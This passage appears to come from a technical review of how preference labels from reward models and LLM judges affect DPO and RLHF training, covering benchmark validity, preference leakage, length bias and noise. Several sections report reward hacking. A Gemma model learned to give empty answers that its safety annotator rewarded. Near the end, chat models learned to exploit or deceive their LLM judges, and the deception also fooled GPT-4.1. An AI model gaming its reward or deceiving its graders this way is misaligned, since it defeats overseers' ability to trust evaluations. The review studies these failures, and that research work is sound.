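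By contrast, a reward model's accuracy in ranking 20 well-known chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes. This can happen because random errors cancel out over hundreds of comparisons between two chatbots, whereas DPO trains on the individual labels, including the errors. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B's ranking of the 20 chatbots had a correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking, but the model agreed with only 56.6% of individual votes, fewer than a rule that always picks the longer response (59.8%).

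These correlations are fragile. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and 0.77 was among the highest of the many measures' correlations. Across all nine models in the table, the correlation between overall agreement and Arena score is about 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models.

RewardBench did worse, since higher RewardBench scores went with lower Arena scores among these reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists the OffsetBias model at 89.0 on RewardBench and a later version of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork classifier at 94.3. The models trained on labels from OffsetBias and the Skywork classifier had Arena scores of 1200 and 1173, respectively.

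Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and differences near the top of a leaderboard can come from tuning to the test, so their results don't show that a worse RewardBench score is a good sign. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 highest-scoring reward models shared a base model or had very similar training data. They also found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably raise scores on seven newer tests.

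### Correct answers reverse the RewardBench order

PPE also tests whether an annotator prefers correct answers. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 responses per prompt from one model and paired right answers with wrong ones, so guessing is right half the time. The generative judges chose between the two answers using the judging prompt from either Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The science questions come from GPQA, a graduate-level test, and the instructions from IFEval.

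| Annotator | Mean | General knowledge | Maths | Science | Python code | Checkable instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt | 68 | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard prompt | 63 | 73 | 73 | 56 | 58 | 56 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 66 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 58 |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt | 59 | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 |
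| Llama-3.1-70B, AlpacaEval prompt | 59 | 66 | 66 | 56 | 52 | 56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 |
| Always the longer response | 46 | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 |

On RewardBench, the Skywork classifier scored about ten points higher than the Llama judge. Here the judge scores seven points higher, which makes it less surprising that *AIR* favours the judge's labels.

The prompt matters nearly as much as the annotator. Claude's accuracy on maths was 23 points higher with Arena-Hard's prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, than with AlpacaEval's. On the human votes, the two prompts were within about two points of each other for both judges. Drafting an answer first seems to help mostly on questions that have right and wrong answers.

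The judge's seven-point lead is over the first release of the Skywork classifier, which Frick and colleagues tested, while *AIR* and the checklist study used version 0.2. Liu and colleagues, who work at Skywork, report that version 0.2 scores 61.9% on the correctness test and 63.6% on the human votes, which would shrink the judge's lead to about a point. The new version may not be the reason for the higher scores, though, because Malik and colleagues tested both releases on RewardBench 2 and got 75.8 for the first and 75.3 for the second. The software setting that Skywork warns about could explain why the first release did so badly in PPE, in which case its Arena result may also be too low.

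### Other tests of the benchmarks

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark covering 49 kinds of request, also ranks the Llama judge (0.689) above the Skywork classifier (0.602). To check the benchmark, the researchers had classifiers pick the best of five responses, and its scores predicted the quality of the picks better than RewardBench's did. But they trained no models and left generative judges out of the check. Their labels also came from GPT-4, which scored the responses one at a time and agreed with people on 75–78% of a sample. GPT-4o topped the leaderboard, perhaps partly because related models rate responses similarly.

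The evidence from actual training is mixed. Malik and colleagues trained models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, using 17 different reward models. Their starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Low reward model scores on RewardBench 2 went with weaker trained models. But reward models from the same lineage as the starting model all produced models about as good as the DPO one, even though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5.

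*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) reports correlations above 0.8 between its benchmark and PPO results for ten reward models. These models were trained from two base models on between 50,000 and 400,000 pairs, so they probably varied widely in quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

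Benchmarks may identify bad annotators but not reliably rank decent ones, except perhaps when the benchmark closely matches the task. In *Libra*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on maths problems with labels from seven annotators, including classifiers and generative judges. Each annotator marked responses as correct or incorrect without a reference answer, and each pair contained one response marked correct and one marked incorrect. Annotators that were more accurate on the paper's own benchmark tended to produce models that scored higher on AIME, an American maths competition. Judges that reason at length did best on both measures. On the benchmark, the Skywork classifier was right 55.1% of the time, and the best judge, which the researchers trained for the task, was right 81.7% of the time.

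That is the most direct DPO evidence for generative judges over classifiers, but it covers only maths. The benchmark also contains answers to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, which were used to test the trained models. This overlap makes a close correlation easier to get.

### Graders that disagree

Automatic graders can rank the same models in opposite orders. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports RLHF runs that start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the Arena experiment did, and include four of the same reward model families. The table shows the paper's automatic scores next to the human votes.

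| Reward model | Arena score (votes, DPO) | Arena-Hard (RLHF) | AlpacaEval (RLHF) | WildBench (RLHF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1178 | 42.3 | 23.7 | −0.9 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 | 45.3 | 48.6 | 19.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 1176 | 39.8 | 50.0 | 20.8 |
| Skywork 27B | 1173 | 39.2 | 50.6 | 19.5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 | 37.3 | 51.7 | 30.7 |

Arena-Hard ranks the four reward models in the same order as the voters did, apart from a tie, and in both cases only InternLM2 7B improved on the starting model. AlpacaEval reverses the order and shows every model roughly doubling its score. The training methods differ and some gaps are tiny, so the match between Arena-Hard and the votes could be luck. The disagreement between the two automatic graders is less likely to be luck, because they graded the same models. A researcher who used only one of them would have judged three of the four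 runs a success or a failure depending on which one it was.

### When the annotator and the grader share tastes

A grader may favour a model because the training data came from that grader or a closely related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this using GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both data sources and graders. Each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They then compared the fine-tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. The graders for each pair included the source of each model's training data.

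Let $w_{ij}$ be the win rate that grader $j$ gives to student $i$, and let $m_i$ be the average of the two graders' rates for that student. The leakage score is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{11}-m_1}{m_1}+\frac{w_{22}-m_2}{m_2}\right)$$

If each student's win rate is 62% when its own teacher grades and 38% when the other teacher does, the score is $12/50 = 24\%$. When the students are evenly matched like this, the score equals the difference between those two win rates in percentage points.

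| Teachers and graders | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score in the last row measures disagreement between graders, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o and Llama are fair. Two graders with the same bias get a score of zero. GPT-4o and Llama may favour the same kinds of answers, and a model trained to get high ratings from one would then get them from the other.

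These student models were trained to reproduce their teachers' answers. For DPO, the researchers first fine-tuned Mistral-7B on human-written data, sampled two responses per prompt, and had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them. The leakage score fell to an average of 5.2% (7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2). A drop makes sense, since the annotator only chooses between two responses instead of writing a whole answer. This figure comes from one pair of annotators and one small model.

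Even so, 7.7 points is more than most of the Arena-Hard gaps between labelling methods in *AIR*. Comparisons between judge prompts are fairly safe, because the same judge labels the data in every condition and its biases should help all the trained models. Those biases would distort the result only if they affected the labels more strongly under one prompt than another. Comparing a generative judge with a classifier is riskier, because the grader on most chat benchmarks is also a generative judge.

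Using a different model from the same family as the grader reduces leakage but doesn't remove it. In the fine-tuning setup, leakage was 8.9% for closely related models and 2.8% for older ones from the same company. When asked, the graders mostly couldn't recognise their own students' answers. But a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the students had picked up recognisable habits. Rewriting the answers to neutralise style cut leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format cut it to 9.8%. Maths questions showed the least leakage.

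### Correcting for length

The best-known bias among graders is a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it with a logistic regression that predicts the grader's choices from which two models are being compared, the difference in length between their answers and the difficulty of the prompt. The corrected win rate is what the regression predicts for answers of equal length. In simplified form, the predicted win rate is $\sigma(a + b\ell)$, where $a$ is the model's advantage, $\ell$ is the difference in length and $b$ is how strongly the grader favours length. If $a = 0$ and $b\ell = 0.4$, the model's win rate is 60% before the correction and 50% after it.

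Chatbot Arena's style adjustment works similarly but also covers formatting such as headings and lists. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, it lowered the scores of all nine trained models by 2 to 7 points and the starting model's score by 1. The best model's lead over the starting model fell from 38 points to 32, so voters preferred it mostly for reasons other than measurable style.

A regression that corrects for length cannot separate padding from useful detail. If longer answers are better on some prompts, the regression attributes part of their quality to length, and the correction removes it. AlpacaEval's version also doesn't correct for other habits that raise a model's score, such as a confident tone.

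### How much is chance

A benchmark with few prompts gives noisy scores even if the grader is perfect. For win rates near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and 1.8 on AlpacaEval's 805. If the errors in two models' scores are independent, reliably detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes about 4,800 prompts. Somewhat fewer are needed in practice because both models answer the same prompts, but that is still far more than these benchmarks have. The Arena intervals of about 10 rating points either way correspond to only 1.4 percentage points of win rate.

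Small gains on AIME need the same caution. In *Libra*, Zhou and colleagues used labels from the best judge to raise one model's score from 55.5% to 57.7% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 43.3% on the 2025 problems. Each year has 30 problems, and they sampled 32 answers to each, so every score has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. The trend across seven annotators is better evidence than either gain.

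None of these figures includes the noise from training. Two DPO runs on identical data can produce different models if the pairs come in a different order, and the Arena intervals cover only the uncertainty from the votes. Frick and colleagues trained only one model per reward model, so their experiment can't measure this noise. The best available hint of its size is still the half-point of apparent chance variation among *AIR*'s pairwise prompts. Measuring it would take several runs that differ only in random seed, all scored by the same grader.

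## Published training recipes and relabelled datasets

Developers who publish a DPO recipe sometimes report what happened when they changed the annotator. These comparisons are closer to everyday practice than *AIR* or the checklist study, but something else usually changed too, such as the annotator's size, its training data or the mixture of prompts.

### Five judges for the same responses

*Tulu 3* (2024) adapts the UltraFeedback pipeline. GPT-4o rates every response on the same four aspects, and the mean of these ratings is the response's score. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one, and a randomly drawn response with a lower score becomes the rejected one. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter model has 271,409 pairs.

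To pick a judge, the developers had five models label the same responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The average in the table covers 12 benchmarks.

| Judge | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 60.4 | 20.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 59.9 | 20.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56.9 | 60.1 | 21.4 |
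| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 58.2 | 18.6 |

The averages differ by only 0.7 points. The developers did not repeat any of these runs, but they repeated the preceding stage, instruction fine-tuning, with five random seeds. The resulting 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 59.8 and 60.1. If DPO is about as noisy, the gap between the first and last judge is probably real, but the order of the top three could be due to chance. The noise may be larger, though, since three seeds for the 70-billion-parameter model gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6.

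Most of the 12 benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, maths or code, and the labels barely affected those scores. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, all five models scored within half a point of each other. IFEval and AlpacaEval account for more than half of the gap between the models trained on labels from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The choice of judge is therefore likely to matter more for chat than the averages suggest, though a 2-point difference on AlpacaEval could be due to chance.

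The comparison varies the judge but not the format, so it can't show whether rating responses works better than choosing between them. While designing their data, the developers also used a length-normalised version of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. This may have reduced the effect of any differences in how much the judges favour long answers.

*Tulu 3* also tests whether using more pairs per prompt helps, by expanding UltraFeedback from one pair per prompt (64,000 pairs) to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs. Keeping all six possible pairs for every prompt would give about 384,000, so the largest set can have left out very few close pairs. The model trained on it did about as well on average as the one trained on the smallest set, but slightly worse on AlpacaEval and two other tests. Adding new prompts, however, improved scores on several benchmarks. Developers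 with plenty of prompts thus seem to lose little by discarding most of the pairs from each one.

### Labels that a second annotator rejects

Labels from different judges can produce similar models even when the judges disagree about many pairs. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the responses in five open DPO datasets with FsfairX, a classifier reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer), the classifier gave the chosen response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. It did so more often in the fifth, a dataset of code, perhaps because faults in code are easier to spot.

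The researchers call the remaining pairs misaligned, but a disagreement doesn't show which annotator is wrong. Suppose the original labels are right with probability $p$, the classifier is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They then agree on a share

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

of the pairs. An agreement of about 75% is possible with quite different error rates, and these determine whether it helps to drop the disputed pairs. The last two rows of the table use the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, under which $n$ pairs with a share $e$ of random errors are worth about $n(1-2e)^2$ clean pairs.

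| | Labels 85% right, classifier 85% right | Labels 95% right, classifier 77% right |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 75% | 74% |
| Wrong labels before filtering | 15% | 5% |
| Wrong labels after filtering | 3% | 1.5% |
| Value before filtering, in clean pairs per 100 | 49 | 81 |
| Value after filtering, in clean pairs per 100 | 66 | 70 |

In the first case, the filter makes the dataset more useful despite removing a quarter of it. In the second, it makes the dataset less useful because most of the labels it removes were right. The calculation also assumes that errors are random. If both annotators favour long answers, they agree on the wrong label when the worse answer is longer, and the filter keeps those pairs.

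Djuhera and colleagues dropped the pairs with disputed labels, rather than reversing the labels, and built a new mixture, UltraMix, from the rest. Their first version also required a clear, well-written prompt, as rated by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a chosen response with a reward above the lowest quarter of its dataset. For code, the reward had to be in the top fifth. After removing duplicates, they had 170,000 pairs. This version did badly on some tests of maths, code and instruction-following, so they added 17,000 maths and code pairs and then 3,000 pairs of information-seeking and reasoning prompts. The final mixture of 190,000 pairs is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets.

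They trained eight models on each mixture with the same settings and averaged their scores on 14 benchmarks. The table shows the gain in points over training on TuluDPO.

| Mixture | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 pairs | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| 187,000 pairs | 1.40 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| 190,000 pairs | 2.08 | 2.49 | 1.64 |

The final mixture beat TuluDPO for all eight models. Filtering by prompt quality and reward produced only about a seventh of the mean gain, and two models did worse with the filtered data alone than with TuluDPO. The rest of the gain came from adding 20,000 pairs, which changed the balance of tasks. These pairs had also passed the reward check, so better labels may have contributed, but the result is mostly evidence about the effect of the prompt mixture.

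The researchers revised the recipe after seeing scores on the same benchmarks they used to judge the final version, so the gains could be smaller on new tests. None of the 14 benchmarks measures the quality of open-ended chat. Their account of the task balance is hard to rely on because they put the share of maths in TuluDPO at 17% in one place and 5.3% in another.

HelpSteer was the weakest of the four general datasets, raising the Llama model's average by only 0.35 points compared with no preference training. Many of its pairs had nearly equal rewards, but the dataset is also small and has more poorly written prompts. The researchers describe its labels as based on mean ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) collected both ratings and direct preferences for the same responses, so developers could train one DPO model on each kind of label and compare them. Djuhera and colleagues did not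 make that comparison.

### From PairRM to ArmoRM

PairRM is a small classifier that reads two responses together and outputs a number estimating how much better the first is. ArmoRM, one of the classifiers in the checklist study, scores each response separately. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model. Its developers switched from PairRM to ArmoRM when they relabelled their training data in 2024.

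Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same switch with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*. They used online DPO, in which the model writes new responses during training and the annotator labels them. In each of three rounds, the model wrote one new response per prompt. The annotator ranked it against the two responses from UltraFeedback, and the best and worst of the three formed the training pair.

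The paper that introduced COPO tested it alongside SELM. Both are versions of online DPO that reward the model for exploring unfamiliar responses. When ArmoRM replaced PairRM as the preference labeller, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.67% to 39.21% with SELM and from 35.54% to 41.78% with COPO.

Gains of 4.5 and 6.2 points are large compared with the differences among the Tulu judges, but they aren't evidence that scoring responses separately works better, because ArmoRM and PairRM also differ in size (8 billion and 0.4 billion parameters) and training data. SimPO's switch has the same problem. The gains show that the choice of annotator can matter a lot when one of the options is a very small model.

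Bai and colleagues also compared PairRM with a classifier that learns to label responses during training, following an earlier method called D2PO. After three rounds, the win rate was 22.19% for the model trained with PairRM and 22.03% for the model trained with the classifier. They conclude that the two annotators are about equally good.

That conclusion depends on which model the D2PO run started from. According to the text, it was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but the PairRM figures are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for Zephyr-7B. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 22.92% before this training, and online DPO with PairRM raised it to 33.17%. If the D2PO run started from Llama, the home-made classifier made the model slightly worse and trailed PairRM by 11 points. If both runs started from Zephyr, the two annotators are nearly equal.

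### One response or two with the same small classifier

Afzali and colleagues compared the two formats using annotators of the same size. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same kind of human preference data. One scored each response alone and was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other took both responses together as input, as PairRM does, and labelled a pair by comparing its outputs for the two orders of the responses. The researchers then used each version to label data for training Qwen2.5-7B with their confidence-weighted form of DPO.

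The two datasets were HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The table shows how often a separate reward model scored the trained model's response higher than one from the same model before preference training.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Human, standard DPO | 71.1 | 61.2 |
| Earlier weak-annotator method, standard DPO | 72.0 | 60.1 |
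| Small classifier that reads both responses, weighted DPO | 71.6 | 62.2 |
| Small classifier that scores one response, weighted DPO | 75.2 | 64.4 |

Scoring one response at a time did better than the paired classifier by 3.6 and 2.2 points. The researchers suggest that reading both responses makes the task harder for a small model, and that nothing in the training forces the paired classifier to give consistent answers when the responses are swapped. They also note that discarding examples above a maximum length removed more of the paired data, because each paired input contains two responses. This could explain some of the gap.

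The second row raises a more serious doubt. In a separate test, the annotator from Tao and Li's earlier method agreed with human labels on only 52.6% of HH-RLHF pairs, barely better than chance. If human labels are the target and the annotator's errors are random, the optimal reward gap is $\log(0.526/0.474) \approx 0.10$, so DPO should learn almost nothing from its labels. Yet the model trained on them scored slightly higher than the one trained on human labels.

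The starting models may explain this. Before DPO, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the chosen responses from its own set of labels, so the starting models also differed. The score is only how often the trained model beats its starting model, and a weak starting model is easier to beat. Scores also vary between experiments. For the 7-billion-parameter model with human labels on HH-RLHF, the paper reports 71.1% in one table and 61.8% in another, apparently in the same setting. A 3.6-point gap from single runs is therefore weak evidence for either format.

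### Weak and strong annotators

A larger annotator isn't necessarily much more accurate. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 classifiers of four sizes on human preferences and measured their agreement with other human labels. Agreement rose only from 62.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 65.7% with 7 billion. They did not train models on the larger classifiers' labels.

The data an annotator was trained on can matter more than the annotator's size. Another experiment used online DPO to train Qwen2.5-3B with two annotators of about 0.5 billion parameters each. One was an existing reward model, and the other was a classifier that the researchers had trained on responses from a fixed dataset.

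| Annotator | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 85.3 | 66.9 |
| Their classifier, standard loss | 56.3 | 44.1 |
| Their classifier, confidence-weighted loss | 55.1 | 46.2 |

The researchers attribute the drop to a mismatch between the responses their classifier was trained on and the new ones the model wrote during training. Such a mismatch would also matter in ordinary DPO whenever a developer uses a classifier to label responses unlike those in its training data. Weighting by confidence didn't help, presumably because a classifier can mislabel unfamiliar text with high confidence.

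Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a wider range of annotators in online DPO. They mainly asked whether selecting informative pairs for labelling is worthwhile. Their selection method took about 20 times as long as random choice and rarely gave better win rates. The random-choice runs also allow a comparison of annotators: DeBERTa-v3-large, a small older reward model; a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters; Beaver-7B, which specialises in safety; and judges from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

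Each annotator also graded the models trained on its labels, so the win rates of different annotators aren't comparable. A fairer measure is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives this change in percentage points, averaged over three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B) with three random seeds each.

| Annotator | Harmlessness prompts | Helpfulness prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
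|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −9.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Skywork 8B | 0.6 | 0.1 | −9.8 |
| Beaver-7B | −3.6 | | |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.3 | | |

Oh and colleagues emphasise the first column, where the weak annotator did great damage and the strong one did none. On UltraFeedback prompts the result is the reverse, so annotator strength alone can't explain both columns.

Most of these large losses seem to come from a few failed runs. With Skywork labels on UltraFeedback, the Llama model's accuracy fell by 10.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17.9 over three seeds. Two runs with almost no change and one with a loss of about 31 points would give these figures. The other two models' results fit the same pattern, with one loss of 27 to 30 points each. A researcher who did only one run per annotator would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem in each case.

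Such a collapse can have different causes. In one Gemma run with Beaver labels, responses initially averaged 206 characters, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. Beaver still preferred them to the original model's responses more than 70% of the time. The model had learned to exploit a flaw in Beaver, which apparently rates empty responses as safe. With Skywork labels on UltraFeedback, however, Skywork preferred the Llama and Qwen models' responses to the original model's only 46% and 43% of the time on average. Their failed runs therefore look more like unstable training than exploitation of the annotator.

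Because ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of responses, a weak annotator is probably less dangerous there than these online results suggest.

Oh and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback prompts with labels from GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 Mini and the full GPT-5, and none of these judges caused such collapses. Average benchmark accuracy changed by 0.31, −0.09 and 0.09 points respectively. As with the five Tulu judges, replacing one capable generative judge with another made little difference on standard benchmarks. The models' win rates were 53%, 58% and 55%, but without a common grader we can't tell which judge's labels produced the best chat model.

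## Results from best-of-n selection and online reinforcement learning

Several direct comparisons of pointwise and pairwise judges use best-of-n selection or online reinforcement learning instead of DPO. These methods use labels differently, so the results may not apply to DPO.

### How these methods use labels

Best-of-n selection leaves the chat model unchanged. The model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, an annotator (often a classifier reward model) scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Because the method picks the top score, it favours responses that the annotator overrates. If scoring errors vary as much as true quality and both follow normal distributions, on average half of the winner's apparent lead over the average response is error.

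In online reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new responses during training, and a judge scores them as they come. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt, often eight, and compares each reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. $A_i$ depends on how far apart the scores are, so two judges that rank the responses identically can still produce different models.

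Ordinary DPO uses fixed labels, so the model can't generate new text during training and learn what the judge overrates. Online reinforcement learning repeatedly trains the model on the judge's scores for its new text, so a judge that labels DPO pairs well may still fail as an online reward. A judging format may also do well online because it is harder to exploit, which matters much less in DPO.

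### Ratings against choices

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early comparison of pointwise scoring and pairwise choice. Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the responses one at a time from 1 to 7 and separately chose between them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. People did both tasks for 500 pairs.

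The researchers converted the ratings into preferences and compared them with the choices. The paper's introduction reports that the two formats disagreed in 58% of cases for human annotators and 59.4% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its tables swap the two figures. Most disagreements involved a tie.

| Outcome | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats pick the same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
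| Only one format ties | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| The formats pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

DPO leaves out ties, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings would give usable labels for 43% of pairs and its choices for 53%, but only 23% of pairs would be usable in both formats. Within that 23%, the ratings and choices favour opposite responses 38% of the time. The format therefore affects both which pairs are used and how they are labelled. Its effect is much larger here than in *AIR*, where He and colleagues found that labels from different prompts were highly consistent. Some of the disagreement is probably because the responses were close in quality, since they all came from one weak model. The judge was also weak, although GPT-4's ratings and choices still disagreed in 50% of cases.

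The disagreement between human ratings and choices may have little to do with format, because different people gave them, and people often disagree even when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's pairwise choices agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side recorded a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and choices agree about 63% of the time. Differences between people can't explain the disagreement for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did both tasks at temperature zero.

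The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. The rating-trained model's picks won 39.2% of comparisons and the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1%, against 33.9% without selection. When people rated the responses separately instead, selection with the rating-trained model gave a gain of 5.0 points over no selection, and selection with the choice-trained model gave a gain of 4.3.

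Each grading format favoured the reward model trained on the same format. The researchers found the same pattern in three more experiments with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the grader. The table shows the percentage-point advantage of using matching labels in each case.

| Experiment | Lead of choice labels when the grader chooses | Lead of rating labels when the grader rates |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, human graders | 5.9 | 0.7 |
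| Best of 64, smaller reward models | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted into pairs | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on the selected responses | 1.3 | 1.0 |

All eight differences are in the same direction, but many are small. With 553 instructions, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 3 points, so the human raters' 0.7-point lead is too small to be evidence by itself. In the last three rows, GPT-3.5-Turbo also graded models built on its own labels, so the same biases in its labels and grades may have raised the scores.

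The labels in the third row are the most like DPO's, because both reward models were trained on pairs. Compared with fitting the ratings directly, converting them into pairs raised the win rate by 1.1 points with one grading format and lowered it by 1.7 with the other. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from other studies that converted numerical labels into pairs. Only the last row involves training the chat model itself, and there the leads shrink to about a point. The evaluation format can evidently affect which labels look better, but this experiment gives little reason to expect a large effect after training.

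### When the model can exploit the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used LLM judges to provide the reward in GRPO. A fixed, stronger judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, labelled the data used to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It later graded the chat models trained with those judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned at length first. The reward was the probability-weighted score on a scale from 0 to 9.

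Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while their scores from the stronger judge fell sharply. Using a larger judge delayed this but didn't prevent it. Models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters also improved their scores from the stronger judge. But when the researchers read the highest-scoring model's outputs, they found it had learned to deceive judges instead of giving better answers. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which grades a newer version of Arena-Hard, so a high score on that benchmark wasn't evidence of a good model.

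Agreement with the stronger judge on fixed responses didn't predict these results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 0.88 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.86. Written criteria from the stronger judge raised the non-reasoning judge's score to 0.90, but the chat models still learned to exploit that judge.

In a smaller experiment with pairwise choice, a response's reward was the share of the other responses in its group that it beat. As with pointwise scores, the model trained with the non-reasoning judge exploited it, and the model trained with the reasoning judge earned high ratings partly by deception. The second model scored 86.2 on Arena-Hard's hard prompts, compared with 39.1 for a model trained with a pointwise reasoning judge. This gap is poor evidence that pairwise labels work better, because the pairwise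 judge was twice as large and deception inflated the scores. Arena-Hard also grades by comparing two answers, which may have favoured a model trained on comparisons.

Pairwise training took roughly six times as long as pointwise training on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Liu and colleagues therefore didn't run it at a larger scale.

### One, two or three responses at a time

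*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared four judging formats in an experiment on open-ended chat. Qwen3-1.7B was both the judge and the starting model. For each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, the model in training wrote eight responses. The judge scored them one at a time, each paired with one randomly chosen response (the pivot), in all possible pairs, or in all possible groups of three. The table gives win rates, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2.

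| Format | Sets to judge per prompt | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One response | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with a pivot | 7 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 28 | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All groups of three | 56 | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

On all three measures, judging all pairs of responses worked better than judging each response alone. But the judge saw each pair in both orders, so each response's pairwise reward was an average of 14 scores, while its pointwise reward was a single score. Averaging could explain much of the gain, and the researchers did not test averaging 14 pointwise scores per response.

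The pivot format is a fairer comparison, because all responses except the pivot get only two scores. It leads pointwise scoring by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.5 points, but without the length correction it falls 3.4 points behind on AlpacaEval 2. It is also the format closest to DPO with one pair per prompt judged in both orders. As *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out, comparing only some pairs saves computation but makes each reward depend on the chosen partner. An unusually good or bad pivot could therefore distort the scores.

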